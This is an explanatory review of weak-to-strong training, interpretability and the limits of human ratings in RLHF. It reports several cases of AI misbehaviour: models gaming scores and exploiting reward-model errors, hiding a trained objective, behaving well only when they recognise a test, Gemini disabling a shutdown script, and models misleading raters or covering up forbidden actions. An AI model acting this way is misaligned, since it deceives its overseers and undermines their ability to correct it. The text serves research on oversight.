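Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting. This rules out the simplest version of the worry about RLHF, that a model can never become better than its raters. On the language benchmarks, larger students recovered more of the gap. On chess they recovered less, and some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model with no extra training.

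Reward modelling, the second step of RLHF, is the task closest to RLHF, and it had the worst results. In a talk the following summer, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) said that it was the task he really cared about and that the results were not as good as the team had hoped.

The paper words its conclusion more strongly in some sections than in others. The results section says that naive human-level supervision "will be insufficient" for superhuman models and calls for qualitatively new techniques. The introduction says that naive RLHF will likely scale poorly without additional work, and the abstract says that it may. OpenAI's announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), says that it "could scale poorly". Leike was more cautious still, calling the result "some amount of evidence" that RLHF won't scale. He said this was reasoning by analogy, because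 people are different from small models, and added that people weren't yet weak supervisors.

The weaker wordings seem right, partly because the reward-modelling task treated human raters' verdicts as the correct answers. People are supposed to be the weak supervisors in this analogy, but here the small model filled that role by imperfectly predicting the raters' preferences. A large model may be able to tell whether a program works without being able to predict which of two polite replies a contractor preferred. In that case, a low PGR would show that raters' tastes are hard to predict, and reveal little about tasks where the model can find the answer and the rater can't. Burns and colleagues listed the difference between the benchmarks and reward modelling as an open question.

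### Letting the student disagree

The most successful improvement rewarded the student for trusting itself. Burns and colleagues added a confidence term to the training loss, which amounts to replacing the supervisor's label with a mixture:

$$L = \text{CE}\Big(f(x),\; (1-\alpha)\,f_w(x) + \alpha\,\hat f(x)\Big)$$

CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for predictions that differ from a target. $f(x)$ is the probability the student gives to "yes", $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's probability, and $\hat f(x)$ is the student's current answer, rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student's answer rounds to 1, and $\alpha$ is 0.75. The target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83, so training pushes the student towards its own answer. The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and grows over the first fifth of training, which gives the student time to learn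 from the supervisor's labels what the task is.

With the largest student and the smallest supervisor, this raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made little difference or slightly hurt performance when the two models were closer in size. The rounding rule also assumed that half the answers in each batch were "yes", which was true of these benchmarks because the researchers had balanced them. According to OpenAI, the method didn't work on the ChatGPT preference data.

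EleutherAI, a research group that studies open models, repeated the experiment with a supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion. Plain weak-to-strong training worked on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. The confidence term beat plain training on 16 of them, but the difference was too small and uneven to be statistically convincing. This is consistent with the original result, which was also weak for models of about this size. EleutherAI's other modifications, such as having a student relabel its own training data, mostly didn't help either.

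Burns and colleagues also tried bootstrapping, in which a small model teaches a slightly larger one, which teaches a larger one still. Bootstrapping with two intermediate models considerably improved the results on chess, especially for the biggest students. It helped only a little on the language benchmarks and not at all on reward modelling. This makes sense, because bootstrapping can only help if models learn better from teachers closer to their own size, and that was true only of chess.

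For reward modelling, the best remedy was to first train the student on the prompts and responses without showing it which response the raters preferred. This added 10 to 20 points of PGR. Also stopping training at the best point raised PGR to 30–40%, but finding that point required the correct answers, which the researchers called cheating. Some of the text may have come from people or stronger models, which could have given the student extra help.

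### When the teacher's mistakes are easy to copy

A student that learns from a weak teacher has to ignore the teacher's mistakes, and some kinds are harder to ignore than others. Random errors cancel out over many examples, but if the teacher always marks the longest answers wrong, the student can easily learn to do the same. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same number of errors in different places, and found that students' results varied enormously.

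The most worrying experiment made copying trivial by adding a sentence to each question that stated the weak supervisor's answer. The average PGR fell to 0.002, from around 0.2 in the original tasks. With the confidence term, PGR was only 0.05, compared with the high of around 0.8 in earlier results, although the term still helped on a few tasks.

The researchers were concerned because future models, having learned from so much human writing, will probably be very good at predicting what people think. But the small models' mistakes were hard for larger models to reproduce, and larger students copied them less often. So the main experiments may make weak supervision look better than it will be when people are the supervisors. Raters' preference for flattery, for example, is a systematic error that is easy to learn. The experiment with the added sentence is an extreme case, since no real model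 is given its rater's verdict in the question, but RLHF on a very capable model may fall somewhere between that case and the main experiments.

Burns and colleagues also point out that the models may have seen the tested knowledge before. Simple science questions, for instance, are all over the internet, often with answers written by people who know them. A superhuman model's most important knowledge might never have been written down, and could be harder to bring out. They checked this by using AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise newer image models trained on unlabeled pictures. PGR was still around 50%, so at least some knowledge of this kind is accessible.

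Another experiment in the paper is closer to developers' practice of rating models' work on tasks people can judge and hoping the models also do well on the rest. The researchers trained models on the correct solutions to easy chess puzzles to see whether they would improve on hard ones. The models improved on the test puzzles overall, but on the hard puzzles they did no better than without the training.

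The experiments could also be too pessimistic, because human raters understand far more of what they are judging than the weakest supervisors did. Those supervisors resembled GPT-2, which could barely write coherently. Burns and colleagues suggest that developers might only have to bridge a gap equivalent to a 10,000-fold difference in computing power, much less than the largest gap they tested, though nobody knows how to place a human rater on that scale.

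### Why a student can beat its teacher

Theorists have since found several conditions under which weak-to-strong training must work. The neatest result comes from *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), and applies to predicting numbers with squared error. Let $f^*$ be the truth, $w$ the weak teacher and $s$ the student. Then

$$\|s - f^*\|^2 \;\le\; \|w - f^*\|^2 - \|s - w\|^2$$

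The student's error is smaller than the teacher's by at least the amount the two disagree. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the two disagree by 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20.

The inequality has a geometric proof. Each possible set of predictions is a point in space. The student can reach only some of these points, and training takes it to the one nearest the teacher. If the truth is also reachable, and the reachable region is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), then the lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth meet at a right angle or wider. Pythagoras's theorem then gives the inequality. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification, which is what most of the experiments involve.

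This would be very useful in practice, because developers can measure how much a student disagrees with its raters without knowing the right answers. But a student flexible enough to match its teacher's predictions exactly won't disagree with it, so the theorem guarantees no improvement. The experiment with the added sentence had the same outcome. If a future model can simulate its raters perfectly, this theorem gives no reason to expect it to do better than them.

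Other explanations depend on stopping in time. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyse a simple neural network that picks up the main pattern in its teacher's labels first and the teacher's mistakes later. If training stops between the two, the student is better than its teacher. If it never stops, the student becomes an exact copy. They also find a limit to the improvement. With error measured so that a model that has learned nothing scores 1,

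$$\text{student's error} \;\ge\; (\text{teacher's error})^2$$

A teacher with an error of 0.1 might produce a student with an error of 0.01, but a teacher with an error of 0.9 can't produce one with an error below 0.81. The worse the teacher, the higher the lowest error its student can reach.

The best time to stop training depends on the teacher's error and on how complicated the true pattern is, and both are hard to know when nobody can check the answers. If the truth combines simple and complicated patterns, one stopping time may not suit them all. In Burns and colleagues' earlier experiments on language benchmarks, choosing the stopping point with the correct answers gave a PGR 10 points higher than choosing it with the weak labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training for too long, and adds that the weak teacher must be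 well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right.

A third group of results formalises the idea that labels only have to point to something the student already knows. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows that a student can learn the easy features of a task from its teacher and rely on its earlier training for features that are too hard for the teacher. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) studies reward models, using a student that starts out knowing roughly where to look for the relevant feature but not exactly what it is. It proves that weak labels are enough for the student to find the feature without losing its other abilities, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels can damage features similar to the one being learned. But the proof doesn't show that the student finds the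 feature more precisely than its teacher.

These proofs assume that the student already has useful knowledge of the task. It is an empirical question whether future models will have a concept of honesty or safety that people would recognise and that a few labels can single out. Burns and colleagues list a positive answer among the assumptions behind their plan.

### Gains that don't travel

Later experiments have mostly confirmed that weak labels can produce a better student, but not reliably. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) reports that students trained directly on weak outputs learned to copy their teachers' mistakes, and did better when the weak examples were used to elicit the students' existing knowledge. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a student to predict whether it can already answer a question, and skips weak labels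 that might do harm. This method outperformed those that always used the labels. Both findings support the idea behind the confidence term, that a strong student should sometimes favor its own answer over its teacher's.

The most relevant recent test is about reward models. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained students with 8 billion parameters on labels from models with between 1 and 2 billion. They then tested each student on its training dataset and on other datasets about the same general quality, such as helpfulness, but with different prompts, response styles and raters.

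Students often did nearly as well as the ceiling on the dataset they had trained on, but much less well on others. In one case, a student beat its teacher by 1.5 percentage points on the harmlessness data it had trained on, but by only 0.5 points on another harmlessness dataset. In another, a student had a PGR of 1,537% on its training dataset but transferred negatively to a different one.

A PGR that high suggests that the measure is no longer meaningful. If the teacher and the ceiling are only 0.1 points apart, a student that gains 1.5 points has a PGR of 1,500%. When the gap is that small, a student can also come close to the ceiling while improving very little on its teacher. Le and colleagues therefore also report gains in percentage points.

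They think that training on weak labels pulls the student's internal representations towards quirks of one dataset. Their remedy penalises the student for moving too far from its original representations. It was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but one student still scored 2.6 points below its weak teacher on an unfamiliar dataset. Reward models in RLHF also have to work outside their training data, because the policy keeps producing new kinds of response.

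### Anthropic's automated researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic gave the problem to AI agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) used two small open models from Alibaba's Qwen series, a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred, similar to the reward-modelling task that had produced such poor results in 2023.

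Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. Each had its own workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or changing how much weight each example received. The agents ran their own experiments and shared findings on a forum. They reached a PGR of 0.97 for about $18,000, so the student did almost as well as if it had trained on the correct answers. When the agents weren't given different starting directions, they soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the researchers' score.

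The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers were tuning known methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents also worked 800 hours in total, compared with about 112 hours for two people working eight hours a day. They could submit unlimited answers and see the PGR each time, so some of the score may come from fitting the test. The agents sometimes gamed the score, and the researchers disqualified any entries where they caught this.

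What the agents invented shows where the improvement came from. One method, which reached 0.78, treats the teacher's label as evidence to weigh against the student's own opinion. Before any training, it asks the student which response is better, with the question phrased in several ways and the responses in both orders. It also estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example. Suppose the student is 90% sure that response A is better, but the teacher, who is right 70% of the time on such examples, prefers B. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is better is

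$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7} \approx 0.79$$

so the corrected label favours A, and the student trains on that. Another method, which reached 0.93, looks inside the student for a pattern of activity that behaves like a judgement of which answer is right. It gives more weight to examples where this judgement agrees with the teacher's. It then adjusts the student so that its verdict stays the same when the two responses swap places. Both methods lean heavily on what the student already thinks.

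The researchers tested whether such methods work elsewhere by applying two of them to new tasks, adjusting only the settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 at checking mathematics and 0.47 at checking code, the latter twice the human baseline. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. It relied on the student's predictions before training, which were much poorer for code.

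The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's real training system and data on how helpful people found its responses. The score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. Wen and colleagues identify the method as the Bayesian one, which had reached 0.78, so the failure doesn't show how the method that reached 0.97 would have done. Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe it instead as the agents' most effective method. Wen and colleagues think Sonnet's untrained preferences between responses were too weak to correct the labels. They had asked for those preferences in only one simple way, and suspect that letting the model reason first might have worked better.

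### What a high score would settle

If PGR were close to 1 on the tasks that worry alignment researchers, weak ratings would be much more useful for training than those researchers feared. Developers could keep collecting human ratings and rely on the model to learn the task despite the raters' mistakes. This would still be RLHF by the 2023 survey's three-part definition, because the confidence term, for example, changes only how a model learns from its labels. The difficulty of rating hard tasks, which the survey labels fundamental, would then be tractable.

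Plain training on weak labels recovered little of the performance gap between the weak and strong models on OpenAI's preference data, and the human baseline in Anthropic's study was also low. Better methods can close nearly the whole gap on one dataset but much less of it on another. On balance, these results support the judgement that ordinary human ratings would leave much of a superhuman model's ability unused, but not the stronger claim that this can't be fixed within RLHF.

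It would also be hard to know whether a fix had worked. Calculating a PGR requires a set of correct answers, and Anthropic's agents made their progress by repeatedly checking against one. For work that nobody can judge, developers would have to choose a method using tasks they can check and then trust it on the rest. The most common problem so far has been that methods fail to carry over to new conditions. EleutherAI concluded that even a model that generalises well needs checking against something more reliable than ordinary human supervision. Weak-to-strong training therefore doesn't remove the need for better ways to evaluate what models do.

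Letting a student overrule its raters also assumes that its own opinion is honest. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their plan assumes models aren't already deceptive before this training begins. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) describes how this assumption might fail. A student could notice which dangerous drugs its teacher has never heard of, and misbehave only when asked about those. A student that fails on unfamiliar questions may instead have learned badly, and it can be hard to tell from the outside whether it is deceptive. But a method that makes the student more confident in its own answers could make a deceptive student harder to correct.

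PGR can't detect this kind of failure, because it measures how much ability the labels bring out. A score of zero means only that the model performs about as well as its supervisor, which is disappointing but not obviously dangerous. Leike raised this objection in 2024 and argued that bringing out a model's full ability would also do much to prevent deception, because developers could use that ability in reward models and monitors. If bad behaviour is easier to detect than to carry out, a monitor using its full ability would catch a misbehaving model of its own size. He conceded that a deceptive model could behave well almost all the time and wait for a rare opportunity.

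Even an honest reward model with a high PGR might fail when used to train a policy. The policy would learn to exploit the reward model's few remaining errors, as Gao and colleagues found with ordinary reward models. Burns and colleagues measured how accurately their reward models predicted raters' preferences, but left training a policy against them for later work.

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field, says weak-to-strong research aims to find techniques that supervise stronger models better than RLHF does. It estimates that the equivalent of between 2 and 20 people were working on this full time. With so few people working on it, the lack of a dependable method by 2026 is only weak evidence that none exists.

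## Interpretability as a check on what ratings miss

AI assistance and weak-to-strong training are both ways to make better use of imperfect judgements of a model's output. Interpretability researchers instead study the numbers a model computes while producing that output. This matters for RLHF because raters, however skilled or well assisted, normally see only what a model does, and two models can do the same thing for different reasons.

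### Same behaviour, same reward

Suppose two policies give every response the same probability on every prompt used in training. The quantity that RLHF maximises depends only on prompts, responses and their probabilities, so

$$\pi_1(y\mid x)=\pi_2(y\mid x)\ \text{ for all training prompts } x \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; J(\pi_1)=J(\pi_2)$$

Even a perfect reward model gives the same reward to two policies that behave identically in training. If raters catch every bug in the training programs, a policy that reports all the bugs it finds gets the same reward as one that reports only those it predicts the rater will notice. Training may still favour the first policy, perhaps because it is easier to learn, but the ratings would not be the reason.

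The two policies' internal computations can still differ. The second has to compute something about the rater that the first doesn't need, and a researcher who found that computation would know which policy they had before a program came up that nobody could judge. But the difference might not show up on the training prompts. A policy could behave badly only in situations absent from training, and its internal activity might look ordinary until then. The researcher would have to find the dormant mechanism in the model's weights or guess what triggers it.

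Interpretability mainly addresses two of the problems that the 2023 survey labelled fundamental: raters can be misled, and policies can fail in deployment despite correct rewards. It helps less with tasks that are too hard to judge. A model's internal activity might reveal a flaw in a proof that the model calls sound, but only if the model has detected the flaw. Interpretability also doesn't make good feedback cheaper or reconcile people's incompatible preferences.

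Interpretability doesn't replace ratings. A researcher who discovers that a model has the wrong goal still needs a way to train it towards the right one. Interpretability checks can't safely provide the training signal, which is why OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to keep its checks out of training.

### How far doubts about RLHF drove the investment

Interpretability research started with image models, which were not trained on human ratings of their outputs. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls studying the image classifier InceptionV1 with Chris Olah in 2019. They traced how its artificial neurons combined into circuits, small groups that carry out a recognisable step such as detecting a car. Their best-known paper on circuits came out in 2020, two years before OpenAI applied RLHF to ChatGPT.

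Some of the same people then moved on to language models. Their reason, given in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021), was that developers and users kept discovering capabilities and problems in large models years after training, and reverse engineering might explain these problems and help anticipate later ones. The explanation, which testingthewaters (2026) quotes at length in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, doesn't mention human ratings.

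OpenAI's record also suggests that judging RLHF's problems fundamental was not enough to make a lab prioritise interpretability. In its August 2022 plan, OpenAI called RLHF's dependence on human judgement a fundamental limitation but admitted that it was underinvesting in interpretability. Its doubts about raters led it mainly to build AI assistants to help them evaluate outputs.

The best evidence linking doubts about RLHF to interpretability research is Anthropic's own reasoning. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) described three scenarios for the difficulty of alignment. In the optimistic one, RLHF and constitutional AI are already largely sufficient. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people. The third covers the range between them, and interpretability matters most towards its harder end, where Anthropic thought it might be the best approach available.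 Anthropic's case for interpretability therefore depended on the possibility that RLHF might not be enough.

Anthropic gave a different reason for pursuing interpretability. It expected that if its work on supervision went well, it would produce models that appeared aligned even on very hard tests. Those models might really be aligned, or they might only appear to be. Anthropic thought telling the two cases apart would be nearly impossible with other approaches but "merely very difficult with interpretability". It called the effort to reverse engineer neural networks a "big, risky bet" and hoped it would eventually allow something like a code review of a model.

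According to this argument, better ratings make interpretability more useful, because they remove the obvious failures and leave the ones that look like success. Even if someone had shown in 2023 that AI-assisted raters could judge any output correctly, Anthropic would still have had its reason to study what happens inside its models. That reason also applies to training on verifiable rewards, which uses no raters.

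Interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, according to Wiblin's introduction to a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Chatbots became a large industry in the same years, so the timing can't show what caused the growth. Worries about misled raters also don't seem to have shaped most of the work. *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, part of a review of the field in 2025, lists 33 papers on reverse engineering. It lists fewer in the two areas closest to the worry about raters, with 11 on detecting lies and deception and 9 on extracting what a model knows when its output is false.

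Doubts about RLHF therefore seem to have been a secondary cause. They gave companies another reason to fund interpretability research, which already had its own researchers and questions. The most important doubt, that good behaviour doesn't reveal a model's goals, applies to every method that trains on behaviour.

### Splitting a model's activity into features

At each step, a language model represents the text as a list of thousands of numbers called activations. Early researchers who read these one neuron at a time found that many neurons responded to apparently unrelated things. Cammarata, for example, describes a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

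The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that involves several neurons. Two neurons can hold three concepts this way, in the directions

$$(1,\,0), \qquad (-0.5,\,0.87), \qquad (-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

If only the second concept is present, at strength 2, the neurons' activations are −1 and 1.74. The first neuron helps represent all three concepts, so it is hard to interpret on its own. Someone who knows the three directions can still work out which concept is present, as long as few are active at once.

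In a real model nobody knows the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to find them. It turns the activations $x$ into a much longer list of features $f$, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original from those:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the basic version, training adjusts the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$ to minimise

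$$L = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Each column of $W_d$ is a candidate concept. Researchers look at the passages that activate a feature most strongly and label it, for example, as "legal language" or "bug in code".

Researchers hope that sparse reconstruction will produce features that people can understand and that the model really uses, but this loss doesn't reward either property. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data built from features they had chosen, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

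Readable labels aren't much reassurance either. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare the problem to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found regions of its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. Several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

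Tests of whether sparse autoencoders were useful changed minds about them. In a March 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt the detectors hadn't been trained on. A linear probe is about the simplest kind of detector. Researchers collect labelled examples and fit a weighted sum of the activations that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probes did better and needed little compute. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found much the same across many datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Simple methods also did about as well as autoencoders at spotting bad data and misleading correlations, two uses for which autoencoders had seemed promising.

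But a probe can only find what somebody has already labelled. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva et al., 2026) argues that autoencoders have a mixed record because they are strong for discovering concepts researchers don't know but weaker for acting on ones they do. If that is right, the negative results matter less for checking what ratings miss, since nobody has labelled a goal that raters overlooked.

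### A model trained to hide its objective

In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tested whether people could discover a model's hidden goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, they trained a model to have one, then asked teams who didn't know what it was to find it.

"Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" describes a model trained to pursue an objective taken from worries about RLHF. The model was meant to do whatever reward models score highly, even when users wouldn't want it. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish. They trained the model on synthetic documents that described these errors as established research findings. They then trained it to exploit some of the errors, leaving the others out of this training, and to avoid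 revealing what it was doing when asked.

The model also began to exploit errors that it had only read about. If it had learned only a list of odd habits, it would have kept to the ones it was trained on. It had apparently learned the more general aim of getting high scores from reward models, and the habits followed from that.

Four teams then had three days to investigate. They knew the model might have a problem, but not what the problem was or how the model had been trained.

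| Team | Access | Found the objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Three teams | The model's weights and its training data | Yes, all three |
| One team | Conversation with the model through an interface | No |

Noticing odd behaviour, such as adding chocolate to a savoury dish, was easier than connecting it to reward models. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, behavioural attacks and searches of the training data to find what the oddities had in common. With an autoencoder, a researcher could see which features were active while the model behaved strangely, notice that some also responded to text about reward model biases, and trace them to the documents that described those biases.

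The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the teams needed to examine the model's internals. The three winning teams had both the weights and the training data, and the losing team had neither, so the game can't separate their effects. The data was unusually helpful because it contained written descriptions of the errors the model exploited, which a team could find without interpretability by searching for the right words. A model that picked up a bad goal from ordinary RLHF would have no such documents in its training data.

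In a follow-up, researchers who already knew the answer tried eight techniques on the model. Autoencoders could surface relevant features, but some purely behavioural techniques could also reveal the secret. Training had taught the model to keep quiet about its biases in its role as an assistant, but when the researchers had it write the user's side of the conversation, it sometimes discussed them openly. The team without internal access might therefore have succeeded with a better behavioural technique. But developers can train away a known trick of this kind, deliberately or by accident, so it might not work on the next model.

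Anthropic met a less artificial version of the problem later that year, when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, uses this case as its main example. The rate of bad behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, but Sonnet had also become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one.

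Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic took a pair of prompts that differed in whether they looked like a test, and computed the difference between the activations they produced. They then subtracted this difference, called a steering vector, while the model worked:

$$h' = h - \alpha v, \qquad v = h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{ordinary}}$$

Here $h$ is the model's activations and $\alpha$ sets how strongly to intervene. When its awareness of being tested was partly suppressed, Sonnet behaved badly about 8% of the time. People rating its test answers could not have found this, because the answers were good.

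The 8% isn't a clean measurement, because changing a model's activations can have side effects, and Google DeepMind notes that ruling these out is a core difficulty. The fix also required strikingly little understanding. Researchers had spent years improving sparse autoencoders, partly to find cleaner directions for concepts, but a vector from one pair of prompts worked better.

### Google DeepMind's change of aim

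Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders but stopped prioritizing them in March 2025 after the results on harmful intent. By December it had given up the larger goal of fully reverse engineering neural networks. It now picks a concrete safety problem and a task that measures progress on it, and tries the simplest methods first.

One reason was that the team had come to doubt its way of judging autoencoders, which was to measure how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations with a given number of features. Nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a smaller error would let anyone do, so the team thought it learned very little from this measure. It had learned more from definite predictions that failed. For example, it had expected a detector built from a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

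The team also listed obstacles that it didn't expect to disappear soon. Autoencoders leave a substantial reconstruction error. When a researcher switches off one component of a network to see what it does, other components may compensate, so the experiment gives a misleading result. Models also increasingly work through long chains of reasoning and calls to outside tools, which are much harder to trace than a single step.

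New research opportunities were another reason. Models had started to show behaviour worth investigating, such as recognising tests and gaming rewards, and researchers could now practise on models deliberately trained to have a known hidden goal. The team also thought advanced AI was likely enough to arrive within two to five years that it especially valued work that would be useful by then.

One of its examples shows how far the new approach can move from interpretability, since the team didn't need to look at the model's activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused because it couldn't both finish its assigned mathematics problems and be shut down. When the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

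### Anthropic's change of aim

That investigation worked because the model's written reasoning was informative. A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team was worried about losing this source of evidence. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team had moved away from its long-term attempt to fully explain models, towards research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

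One of Lindsey's reasons is the concern that models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that reads only what a model writes will therefore miss more. This is close to the original argument against relying on behaviour, but it uses measurements from real models instead of two imagined policies.

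Another reason is that Anthropic's models have attacked real people's systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and investigators want to know why.

Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had also proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text was going well. Anthropic has trained Claude to do this translation with a method it calls natural language autoencoders. Lindsey reports that the company already runs monitors based on such tools in production, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be its main safeguard.

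Both teams changed direction because full explanation was progressing slowly and current models had given them urgent problems, not because raters had turned out to be good enough. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would change course if other work looked more promising, so its decision to stop prioritizing complete explanation was consistent with its earlier plan. But the code review it hoped for then was supposed to provide strong guarantees of safety if all went well, and a monitor that catches some bad behaviour provides much less assurance.

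### The case for continuing

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* drew objections as soon as it appeared. One commenter argued that nobody could have predicted how Newton's or Darwin's work would change the world, especially by considering only plans that would pay off within ten years. The commenter thought the field had stopped trying to solve the problem and was settling for small reductions in risk. Another commenter replied that most progress everywhere comes from small steps.

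The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* accepts that undirected research might produce the biggest discoveries and says that some of the field should keep doing it. It argues that too many researchers choose such work because they enjoy it, so the next person to join the field should probably do something more practical. The team also says its members disagree about the right balance.

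*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 critique, replies that the balance won't last. It argues that once researchers have to beat simple methods on a task, they will drop projects that would have produced understanding in favor of ones that raise scores. It also points out that when a language model translates activations into text, it can make up the thoughts it reports, and a reader can't trace which part of the activations produced a given sentence. Such a monitor needs an independent check, which a better understanding of the underlying mechanisms could provide.

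Even researchers who published negative results did not rule out continuing the older programme. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says it is reasonable to keep working on more ambitious autoencoders, as long as people don't confuse doing so with believing in the current ones.

Cammarata makes the bolder claim that the field turned to autoencoders because it misread its early evidence. He and Olah had found a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, which they took as an example of superposition. He now says the combination wasn't storing anything, because no later part of the network reads it back out. He blames the muddled neurons in InceptionV1's last layer on flaws in the network's design. After ordinary design improvements, with no change in size or training data, 99–100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret.

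He reports a similar change in language models. In 2023, the median neuron in one study of a small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and another study, which Cammarata had started at OpenAI, explained about 1.7% of neurons. Using better tools on the open model Qwen3-32B, and counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, he estimates that about 90% have one main function, 7% have two related functions and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many neurons that look muddled developed from one idea. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

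If this holds up, researchers can study a network's own parts without a second network that approximates them. That would remove the reconstruction error that discouraged Google DeepMind. The estimates are preliminary, though, and Cammarata says they depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included. testingthewaters adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the findings apply to models whose designs are secret.

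Researchers could also understand individual neurons without understanding the model's goal. In a model with a million neurons, 3% is 30,000, and a tendency to please the rater could depend on some of those, or on how thousands of clear neurons interact. Google DeepMind proposes judging ambitious interpretability work by whether it helps with a real task, and the auditing game is an obvious choice. Researchers could give one team a map of a model's neurons, let another team only talk to the model, and withhold the training data from both.

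## Whether human ratings fail as models improve

AI help for raters, weak-to-strong training and part of the case for interpretability all depend on the prediction that human ratings will become a worse guide to the quality of models' work as the models improve. OpenAI's experiments with summaries showed that raters already miss critical errors in fairly easy work. The prediction also implies that training on ratings teaches models to make errors that people won't notice.

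### Raters with three minutes to decide

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect by having people judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. In one task, the model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. The 35 raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program to solve a difficult puzzle, and ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write and run their own tests.

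As usual in RLHF, the researchers trained the models on substitutes for the raters. For the questions, they used two reward models in separate runs, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they had too few ratings to train a reward model. Their raters had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

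RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but raters approved more of their answers and made more mistakes:

| Measure | Questions, reward model for this task | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in raters' approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Raters' verdicts that were wrong, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
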